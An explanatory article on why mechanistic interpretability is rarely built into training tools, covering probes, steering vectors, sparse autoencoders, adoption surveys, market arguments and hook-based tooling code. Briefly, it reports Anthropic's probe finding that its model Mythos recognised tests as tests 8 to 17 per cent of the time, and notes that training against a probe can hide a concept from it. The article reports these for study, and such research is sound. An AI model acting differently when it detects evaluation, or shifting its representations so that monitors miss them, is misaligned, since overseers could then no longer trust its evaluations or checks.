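# Why mechanistic interpretability is rarely part of the tools used to build AI models

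## What do interpretability researchers and model builders each work with?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the computations inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. They record the numbers that pass through the network, change some of them, and test which parts a given behaviour depends on. Most model builders work without these methods. They choose an architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), gather data, pick a training objective, train the model, test it and adjust whatever went badly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

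Both groups work with a model, which is a very large collection of numbers. Builders decide what goes into it before training and score its outputs afterwards, while interpretability researchers study how it computes its outputs, often for one input at a time.

### How a model is defined and trained

Builders write their models in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch or JAX. The framework stores numbers in tensors, which are arrays such as lists, tables or stacks of tables. A model is a module, a piece of code that takes in a tensor, performs operations on it and returns another. Modules can contain other modules. PyTorch's *Build the Neural Network*, an official tutorial for beginners, defines a model that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. The definition first creates three layers. The first turns the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image into 512 numbers, the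 second turns those into another 512, and the third turns those into ten, one for each class. Between layers, the model changes negative numbers to zero. A function called `forward` then gives the order in which the data pass through the layers. The code takes about a dozen lines and creates 669,706 adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random.

Training needs a quantity to reduce, called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. In PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, the training loop passes 64 images through the network and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with a slight increase in each parameter alone. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next 64 images.

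PyTorch computes gradients by automatic differentiation. While the network runs, it records each operation in a graph. The command `loss.backward()` then goes back through the graph from the loss to the parameters, applying the chain rule of calculus. According to PyTorch's *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd*, the framework builds a new graph after every such pass. So the software tracks the network's inner workings in complete detail, but only for a fraction of a second, to compute gradients.

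The tutorial's network classifies 43.1 per cent of the test images correctly after one pass through the 60,000 training images, and 70.3 per cent after ten passes. Nobody decides how it should tell a coat from a shirt. The loop prints only the loss and the accuracy, so if one of the 512 units in a middle layer has come to respond to sleeves, the programmer will not know.

### What a builder can set

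Building a large language model involves the same kind of loop, with far more choices. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models with their data, code and intermediate versions, so these choices are unusually easy to see. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models stage by stage. Two other papers give exact settings for their own training runs on Olmo models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives them for continued training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and *WildTrace* (2026) gives them for post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

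| What the builder sets | Examples from Olmo models |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 16 layers, 16 attention heads in each, 2,048 numbers per token (OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters) |
| Data | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle (Olmo 3) |
| Objective | Predict the next token; in post-training, imitate example answers, favour better answers over worse ones, earn rewards for correct ones |
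| Optimiser | The update rule AdamW, with a learning rate of about 0.00007, a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay of 0.1 (OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters) |
| Post-training | Two passes through a set of example answers, one through a set of preferences, then 450 steps of reinforcement learning with eight sampled answers per prompt (Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters) |

Builders choose among such settings by comparing results. The Olmo team built its own benchmark suite so that it could make decisions using small models before training a large one. It also ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates. This caution makes sense because training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

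New architectures face the same kind of test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose a public standard for it, modelled on what companies already do. A contributor trains the new design at five budgets, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and fits a curve that predicts the loss at larger ones:

$$\hat{L}(C) = L_\infty + \alpha\, C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how fast the rest shrinks. If the design compares well with the baseline, the contributor trains a 1-billion-parameter version on 160 billion tokens and runs it through benchmarks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a good result in these terms. Its 7-billion-parameter model mixes attention with recurrent layers, keeps most of Olmo 3's other settings, and reaches the same loss on web text with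 35 per cent fewer tokens.

None of these settings specifies a mechanism. Data and post-training give builders the most direct control over behaviour. A team that wants better arithmetic can add arithmetic examples, but that doesn't determine how the network will do the calculations. Architecture comes closest to specifying the mechanism because it fixes which parts of the network can exchange information, but it doesn't assign a function to any part.

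### The parts of a transformer

Olmo and nearly all other large language models are transformers, or hybrids with a transformer's main parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, write one layer as two additions:

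$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. Each head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Certain heads find what followed the earlier "Aunt" and write it into the residual stream at the current position, which makes "Sally" a likely next word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately and transforms the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This description leaves out some rescaling steps that keep training stable.

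The additions matter to researchers because the final vector is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each head and each MLP layer. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single head or layer pushed the model towards "Sally". The builders of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chose to give it 256 heads, but training determined what each one does.

### Features, circuits and activation patching

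An activation is the list of numbers that part of a network produces while processing an input. Researchers search activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or being about a cat. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Features seem to lie along directions in the space of possible activations rather than in individual neurons. Most of the tools below depend on this, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence for it.

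A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. It represents the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, where an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is then a small part of the graph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on some task. Researchers choose the task, how small the circuit must be and how much performance it must recover, so the circuit they find depends partly on their method.

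To find out whether a component causes a behaviour, researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It takes three runs. The first uses a normal prompt and stores all the activations. The second uses a spoiled version of the prompt, on which the behaviour fails. The third repeats one of these runs with a single activation swapped in from the other. If $F$ is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of replacing activation $o$ with $\tilde{o}$ is

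$$\Delta F = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o)$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on a model that correctly placed the Space Needle in Seattle. The experimenters added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable. They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring MLP layers at the words "Space Needle", fairly early in the network, worked, as did restoring attention at the last word of the prompt, later in the network. This method gives causal evidence, but testing every component separately takes a lot of compute because the model has to be run again for each one.

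### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that learns to read one property from a model's activations, while the model itself stays as it is. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

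The blog Astral Codex Ten explains probes with an imaginary AI of three neurons, which is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the activation at some layer averages (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) over sentences about cats and (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) over other sentences. The first and third numbers are higher for cats, and the second is unrelated to them. Suppose also that a probe trained on these sentences has $w = (4, 0, 2)$ and $b = -2.5$. If a new sentence gives the activation $x = (0.3, 0.7, 0.2)$, its score is $4 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.2 - 2.5 = -0.9$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29 that the sentence is about cats.

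A steering vector is a direction that one adds to an activation in order to push the model's behaviour one way:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ to add. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activation over examples with the property and subtract the average over examples without it. In the toy case, $v = (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) - (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.6, 0, 0.3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the activation becomes $(0.9, 0.7, 0.5)$, with its second number unchanged. The score rises to 2.1, and the probe now gives a probability of 0.89.

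The probe's score had to rise because $v$ points the same way as the probe's weights. The more important test is whether the later layers respond, so that the model starts writing about cats. More generally, a probe can find information that the network holds but never uses, so researchers usually follow it with a causal test such as patching. A probe can also miss some of the ways a model represents a concept. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model may have several cat directions, such as one for cats as pets and another for cats in biology, and that the examples may have covered only one.

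Probes and steering vectors need someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Zhang and colleagues give its encoding step, its decoding step and its loss as

$$a = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = a W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

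$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

In the encoding step, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, commonly the one that turns negative numbers into zero. The list $a$ contains the strength of each feature's activity, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which leaves most features at zero.

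Suppose the toy network has an SAE with six features and no bias terms. One feature has the direction $(0.6, 0, 0.3)$ and another $(0, 1, 0)$. For the sentence above, the SAE might set the first to 0.5, the second to 0.7 and the other four to zero, which gives $\hat{x} = (0.3, 0.7, 0.15)$. The third number is off by 0.05, so the squared error is 0.0025. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty on activity adds 0.012. A person then has to work out what the two features mean, for instance by reading the texts that activate them.

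Real dictionaries typically have 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers. For a model with 2,048 numbers per token, that is about 33,000 to 262,000 features, and each layer usually has its own SAE.

It is debatable how much of this work is "mechanistic". According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, the term once meant causal analysis but now covers almost any work with a model's internals. A probe alone does not identify a computation. But probes, steering vectors and SAEs are the methods called interpretability that builders are most likely to encounter, so a fair explanation of why builders seldom use the field's work has to include them.

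### Four things integration could mean

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly by what that knowledge allows people to do, such as control networks better and improve their design. By that definition, the field already aims to be useful to model builders. But "integrating" interpretability into their tools could mean four different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

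*Reading* means inspecting a model's internals from within the tools that builders already use. A builder would look at probes or SAE features as routinely as at the loss curve. Technically, reading starts with a hook, a function attached to part of a model that reads or changes its activations as the model runs. Anthropic has done something similar in safety testing, where it trained a probe for signs that its model Mythos had recognised a test as a test. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic found these signs 8 to 17 per cent of the time. Reading succeeds if the builder learns something from the internals that the outputs would not show, without using too many resources.

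*Editing* means changing a trained model through its internals. The change can be temporary, as with a steering vector, or permanent. For a permanent edit, Zhang and colleagues write the new weights as $\theta' = \theta + M \odot \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change and $M$ is a mask that confines it to the chosen components. They also describe a temporary edit in which Tang and colleagues switched off neurons that respond specifically to Chinese, and the model answered in English instead.

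A successful edit does not show that anyone understood the mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching along a direction changed a model's answer through a route the model had not used before. A builder may not mind, because they need an edit to change the intended behaviour without affecting the rest, and to do so better than a new prompt or more training would.

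*Guiding training* means letting what researchers find inside a model affect how training proceeds. People can do this by hand, choosing different data after seeing what the model has represented. Or they can put a measurement of the internals into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}$$

In the toy network, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}$ could be the cat probe's reading, which training would then push down. The known danger is that training lowers the reading by moving the concept somewhere the probe does not measure. Guidance works only if the model itself changes as the builder intended, and a lower reading is poor evidence of that.

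*Specifying the mechanism in advance* is the most demanding approach. The builder decides before training what some part of the network will compute. In a mild version, the builder adds a component suited to a computation that researchers have found in earlier models, and training sets the weights. A stronger version forces information through units with fixed meanings, as in the concept-bottleneck models that Sharkey and colleagues list among systems interpretable by design. These models must first predict concepts that people have named, then base their answers on those concepts. In the strongest version, the builder writes the weights directly, like a program. In each case, the network has to compute what the builder specified when it runs on real inputs, and builders will also compare its loss and benchmark scores with those of an ordinary model trained on the same budget.

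## How large is the gap, and who has a reason to close it?

Nobody keeps count of how often a finding about one network's internals changes how someone trains the next. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, but it covers a wider field. It measures the influence of "interpretability and analysis" research on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. This category includes any paper that tries to explain the behaviour or inner workings of language systems, so it covers mechanistic interpretability as well as many studies that don't examine a model's internals.

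### Well cited and well liked

Mosbach and colleagues began with every paper that two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, published from 2018 to 2023. They added the papers that cite these or are cited by them, for a total of 185,384, and trained a classifier to sort them by topic. The classifier was right about interpretability 78 and 88 per cent of the time on two sets of papers with known topics.

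A few famous papers receive most of the citations in any field, so averages are misleading. The researchers instead calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper on another topic from the same year. In 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers that year. Most of the citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

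The researchers also surveyed 138 people in the spring of 2024, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five respondents called the research important. Among those who did not work on it, 60 per cent said that it gave them ideas and 65 per cent said that it had changed their view of what models can and cannot do. Most respondents thought that progress in NLP since 2019 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. The people who read or did the most interpretability work rated its effect on progress lower than everyone else did. They may know the field better, or outsiders may see only the famous papers and judge the whole field by those.

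The results are weaker for building models. When respondents rated the importance of interpretability to five areas of NLP, 72 per cent called it very important for work on bias and 63 per cent for work on reasoning. Engineering large language models came last, and 31 per cent said interpretability was not important for it. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most cited papers from outside the subfield, which mostly introduced well-known models, methods and datasets. Semantic Scholar, the database that supplied the citations, labels some of them as highly influential. Such papers often cite interpretability research, but 28 of the 50 had no citation to it with that label.

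The survey also provides little evidence about companies. Doctoral students made up 41 per cent of respondents, and only one respondent worked in industry in a non-research role.

### Does anyone act on the findings?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues from these results that the field's influence is "predominantly conceptual". It points out that most citations do not credit interpretability with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a judgement on their own data.

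Mosbach and colleagues reviewed 456 papers from outside interpretability research that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods. They offered these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models.

The disagreement shrinks when we look at the methods. Mosbach and colleagues cite new ways to use worked examples in a prompt and new ways to reduce bias, some of which grew out of datasets of stereotypes. People can apply such methods to an existing model, and compiling a dataset of stereotypes doesn't require finding a circuit. Pre-training and architecture came up less often. So the study is good evidence that people use analysis of language models, but much weaker evidence that they use mechanistic findings to build models.

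Orgad and colleagues propose a definition that would make such disputes easier to settle. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. For example, if a team was already going to add arithmetic examples to its data, a paper on how the model does arithmetic has not led to an action, even if the team cites it.

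Actionability varies along two dimensions, which the paper calls concreteness and validation. Suppose that researchers find a few attention heads that make a model repeat false statements from its prompt. "This could help to reduce errors" is a vague suggestion, while "Switch off these five heads when the model answers questions about documents" is a concrete one. The concrete suggestion is validated when someone tries it, finds fewer errors, and checks that the model has not become worse at other things.

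A finding can move along both dimensions over time. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the input retrieves stored information. They recommended no particular use for the idea, and Orgad and colleagues rank it low on both dimensions. Later researchers used it to develop methods for editing what a model "knows" by changing selected weights, and those methods rank high on both. Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude also ranks high on both.

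Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8 per cent of submissions to the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference, were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The share is probably higher in the field as a whole, because these researchers chose to submit to a workshop with "actionable" in its name. However, the figure reflects reviewers' opinions and does not show how many of the other submissions anyone went on to use.

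Researchers have proposed many uses for mechanistic interpretability. Zhang and colleagues group the applications they survey under three aims (better alignment, better capability and greater efficiency) and find work in eight scenarios, from safety to efficient training. A builder would want to know whether these methods do the job better than the usual ones. On AxBench, a test of ways to steer language models, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed them.

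### An engineer's complaint from 2023

The demand for that comparison predates the term "actionable". In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained that engineers working on real alignment problems made little use of interpretability tools. He argued that, to an engineer, such a tool is interchangeable with any other means of evaluating or debugging a model, so it should have to compete with all of them and get no extra credit for being difficult or interesting.

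Casper suggested that someone could show a useful understanding of a network by predicting how it will handle unusual inputs, by using that understanding to guide an edit that changes what the system does, or by replacing the network with a simpler program, reverse-engineered from it, that does the same non-trivial task. He thought most mechanistic work fell short because it relied on hand-picked results and on toy tasks, which a person could often have solved by writing a short program. The explanations also took a great deal of expert labour, which would not scale.

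Some of this is out of date. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field's uses for safety, notes that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. But Orgad and colleagues, writing three years after Casper, still list small models, simplified tasks and poor comparison with alternatives among the field's failings. They add that many mechanistic studies explain the prediction of a single token, whereas people use language models to write whole answers.

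### What practitioners use instead

Builders and other practitioners do want explanations of their models. The ones they use mostly come from outside mechanistic interpretability.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and universities between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME, two methods that alter the words of an input and measure how much the model's prediction changes. Someone can run either on a text classifier without knowing how the model works inside. Six people used gradients to estimate which words mattered most. None of the interviewees named circuit analysis, activation patching or SAEs.

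Many interviewees wanted to justify a decision to someone else, for instance by explaining why a model had rejected an insurance claim. A list of influential words can serve that purpose, but a diagram of attention heads probably would not. Even so, 11 of the 15 found their methods insufficient. They complained of high computing costs, unmaintained libraries, and methods that became unworkable on large language models.

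In a newer survey, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 70.6 per cent had used methods that score the importance of each part of the input. As reasons for choosing a method, 52.9 per cent mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind it. Some had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow (38.2 per cent) or did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good (44.1 per cent). Yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer.

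Use of such tools has also grown. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, reports that studies since 2023 have found practitioners adopting interpretability toolkits and adapting SHAP and LIME for their own audiences.

Practitioners will adopt an explanation method that is easy to install, even one they cannot properly check, so a general lack of curiosity in industry does not explain the gap. However, these studies do not focus on the people who train large language models, who could have different reasons for not using mechanistic tools.

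### Publishing without an application

Orgad and colleagues partly blame the way researchers earn credit, because reviewers will accept an interpretability paper for its new method without requiring that anyone has used it. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked for this pattern in 617 papers on explaining models, from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer simple questions about each paper, and it agreed with human readers on 88 per cent of a small sample. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 76 per cent demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit, but only 11 per cent included a study with users, so few tested whether the explanations helped people.

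The reverse problem is that reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". A doctoral student could spend six months getting a known probe to work inside someone else's training code, and find that reviewers see nothing new in it. Developing a slightly different kind of SAE would be a safer project, so it is a sensible choice for the student, but it gives model builders another method to choose from and no evidence about which is best.

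Orgad and colleagues admit that the rest of machine learning rewards novelty too, but most new methods there must beat existing ones on an established benchmark. Any builder can work out roughly what Olmo Hybrid's saving in training tokens is worth, but there is no comparable way to value a circuit that recovers most of a model's performance on one task. Without an agreed measure of success, reviewers can hardly insist that new work improve on earlier results.

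Some researchers also have principled reasons for not trying to help model builders. Orgad and colleagues describe a camp that regards safety as the field's only proper aim, and better performance as a "dual use" problem because it also makes AI more powerful. Others, such as David Bau, defend research driven by curiosity. Several respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues objected to measuring impact at all, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." These researchers choose to keep their distance from model building, or at least do not worry much about it, and better publication incentives would not change their minds.

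### Closed weights and scarce specialists

Most mechanistic methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies keep private for their most powerful models. Orgad and colleagues find it awkward that concern about these models motivates much of the research, while outsiders have to work on open ones. A university team that discovers a faulty mechanism in an open model cannot check whether a company's closed model has it, and the company has to repeat the work before it can act.

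This barrier limits outsiders, but it can't explain how developers of open models work. The Olmo team has complete access to the models it trains, yet it still chose its settings by comparing results.

Expertise is harder to come by than access. To apply a mechanistic method, a builder must know a good deal about the model's internals and learn a specialised software library. Orgad and colleagues say that people from outside the field rarely bother when something simpler is available. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Although their tasks varied, they had nearly identical difficulties: framing the problem, investigating a model with colleagues, and coping with the lack of standard practice across teams. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, even self-described experts turned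 out to be "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching in the course of their work, so a single training course would not be enough.

AI systems might supply some of the missing skill. Barez and colleagues describe language-model agents that choose and run interpretability tools by themselves. In one of their examples, an agent checks a model for a hidden gender bias. Without needing a human specialist to pick the layer or the token, it trains a probe to look for gender information in the activations, turns the probe into a steering vector, and tests whether the model uses that direction.

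An AI agent can also investigate a model without these tools, by writing prompts and reading the answers. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools give agents no clear gain over that approach. Their example is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. If this holds up, a shortage of human experts is only part of the problem, because AI agents gain little from the tools either.

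### Who would buy the tools?

A company could make a business of packaging the expertise, and investors have put a lot of money into one attempt. Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in mechanistic interpretability, raised $50 million in April 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, Anthropic took part in what was reportedly its first investment in another start-up. In February 2026 Goodfire announced a further $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

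The obvious customers are the few laboratories that train the most advanced models. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that they would buy. In a discussion under his essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argued that the two hard parts of using a model's internals in training are getting the method to run on the laboratory's own infrastructure and finding the exact recipe that works on the laboratory's own model. He argued that an outside company can do neither. In his view, the laboratory might pay once for the idea, but its staff would learn enough while implementing it to continue without the company.

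That limits the price, because no laboratory will pay much more for a method than it would cost to rediscover it. Nanda put that cost at $25 million at the very most, and probably far less. He counted about five potential customers, so even if each paid $25 million, the total would be $125 million, a tenth of Goodfire's valuation. He admitted that he might be generalising too much from Google DeepMind. But Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, came to much the same view of selling training methods to the leading laboratories. He called the laboratories "terrible customers", partly because they would have every reason to cut the supplier out.

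Nanda thought that companies which fine-tune open models would be a better market. There are many more of them, and they have less in-house expertise and more unusual needs. Goodfire's products seem to suit such buyers. Latent Space, a technology podcast, describes probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that check each token as a model writes, for customers in regulated industries and others who cannot share sensitive data. Goodfire hopes to use interpretability in training eventually. For now, the clearest commercial case is for reading and editing finished models, which does little to change how people train them.

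### The laboratories that already have everything

Nanda's argument about the market assumes that a laboratory could do the work itself if it wanted to, which is probably a safe assumption. Sharkey and colleagues include employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These employees have colleagues who train the models, have access to weights that outsiders never see, and can try an application without a reviewer's approval. They also have support from leadership. When Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer.

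The companies that train the largest commercial models also have a strong financial motive. Their models cost far more to train than Olmo 3 did, so a finding that saved even a few per cent of the computation would soon cover the cost of the research. If publication habits, closed weights and scarce expertise were the main obstacles, these companies should have been the first to use interpretability in building models.

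By early 2026 there was little sign that it had. Nanda wrote that February that Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's testing. He considered those uses "experimental and non-load-bearing", meaning that no important decision rested on them. He thought researchers had not yet shown that a model's internals were useful for anything important except detecting misuse with probes. All these uses inspect a model that has already been trained. Nanda said he would be very surprised to see internals used in training a leading model in the near future. He thought this would require major gains and serious political will, because the laboratories' highly optimised software is hard to change, but another participant in the discussion estimated that one simple version would take a few days.

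This is the opinion of one person with inside knowledge of one laboratory, and companies have good reason to keep a useful training method secret. But Nanda has no obvious motive to play down his own field. He and colleagues have also urged researchers in the field to be more "pragmatic" and solve specific problems.

Incentives therefore explain a good deal about universities, where a researcher can build a career on findings that nobody has tried to use. They explain much less about the laboratories, which have the means and motive to use interpretability but had still found few uses for it by then. The most likely reason, which Orgad and colleagues concede, is a lack of evidence. A practitioner who mainly wants a better model needs decisive evidence that an interpretability method beats the alternatives with minimal extra effort, and many lines of research have not produced it. Only the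 owners of the largest models can produce this evidence at full scale, because it requires experiments on those models.

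## Why do interpretability tools fit badly into training and serving software?

To study a large model, researchers have to read and change its activations while it runs. They built their tools around research code that runs a model slowly, one operation at a time. Companies use software that gets much of its speed by merging operations and discarding intermediate results, which are often what researchers want to see.

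### How a hook intercepts an activation

PyTorch has hooks built in. When a program calls a module, PyTorch does the following:

1. It passes the module's input to any pre-hooks, which may change it.
2. It runs the module's `forward` function.
3. It passes the module, its input and its output to any forward hooks. If a hook returns a value, that value replaces the output.
4. It hands the result back to the code that called the module, which usually sends it to the next part of the model.

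The later layers then compute on what the hook returned. In the clothing classifier, a hook on a middle layer could print the layer's 512 numbers for each image, or set one of them to zero to see whether the network still recognises coats. The programmer writes a few lines and doesn't change the model's code.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A pre-hook in one MLP layer sets three neurons to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

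According to the documentation of graphpatch, another patching library, hooks can access only a module's inputs and outputs. A researcher who wants an intermediate value from a `forward` function has to rewrite the function. This problem most often affects attention scores, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one.

### Changing "Paris" to "Rome"

Suppose GPT-2, a small and much-studied model, continues "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". To test whether the ninth of its 12 layers already represents the city at the last token, a researcher patches that layer's output from the Colosseum prompt into a run on the Louvre prompt and checks whether the answer changes to "Rome".

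With plain PyTorch hooks, once the model and its tokenizer have loaded, the experiment looks like this:

```python
block = model.transformer.h[8]
saved = {}

def store(module, inputs, output):
    saved["city"] = output[:, -1].clone()

def replace(module, inputs, output):
    output[:, -1] = saved["city"]
    return output

handle = block.register_forward_hook(store)
model(**tokenizer("The Colosseum is in the city of", return_tensors="pt"))
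handle.remove()

handle = block.register_forward_hook(replace)
logits = model(**tokenizer("The Louvre is in the city of", return_tensors="pt")).logits
handle.remove()
```

The expression `[:, -1]` selects the last token of every prompt. NNsight, a library that Fiotto-Kaufman and others built on top of PyTorch, shortens the same experiment:

```python
block = model.transformer.h[8]

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
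    city = block.output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Louvre is in the city of"):
    block.output[:, -1] = city
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The hook version needs two functions, a dictionary to carry the activation between them, and two calls to `remove`. If the researcher forgets the last call, the hook stays on the model and alters the next experiment without an error message. In NNsight, the researcher writes the change where it happens, and the library adds the hooks, runs the model, and removes them.

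If the researcher adds `remote=True`, NNsight sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large open models loaded on its own machines. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for the same purpose, lets researchers run any code inside a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that this makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needs a separate one.

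Neither version of the code is portable, because both rely on GPT-2's layers being named `transformer.h` and each layer returning a plain tensor.

### Rewriting models or wrapping them

Most researchers download models through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face with code for hundreds of architectures. Contributors choose their own names for the parts of each architecture. In GPT-2 the layers are `model.transformer.h`, and in Llama they are `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other.

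Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom's TransformerLens originally dealt with this by reimplementing every model. Developers loaded the weights of GPT-2, Llama or Mixtral into a single transformer class, HookedTransformer, which had hooks in all the useful places, including inside attention. Researchers could request the residual stream entering layer 5 by the same name, whichever model they had loaded.

This design gave the developers a lot of manual work. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a request for money to replace it, explains that every new architecture had to be reimplemented and checked. The copies also differed slightly from the originals. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors in Mixtral's final token scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision. Mixtral sends each token to the few sub-networks, or "experts", that score highest for it. A rounding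 difference can change which experts are chosen, which makes the error larger.

By default, TransformerLens also deliberately changed the model's weights. It merged some scaling steps into neighbouring layers and shifted certain weights to have a mean of zero, which made it easier to work out each component's contribution to the answer. But researchers were then studying activations that did not quite match those of the model other people ran.

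NNsight wraps the original code instead, so it keeps the model's exact behaviour and works with any PyTorch model. However, it inherits the inconsistent names and breaks when Hugging Face changes something.

Dumas (2025) recounts in *nnterp* that Hugging Face changed what layers in Llama and Qwen models return in version 4.54 of Transformers. The layers had returned a tuple, a short list whose first item was the activation tensor, and researchers wrote `output[0]` to extract that tensor. In the new version the layers return the tensor itself, so `output[0]` takes the first prompt in the batch instead.

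So a researcher who ran 32 prompts at once and added a steering vector to `output[0]` would now steer only one of them. Because the shapes fit, the program would still finish, and steering would seem to have little effect. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many experiments but gives no count.

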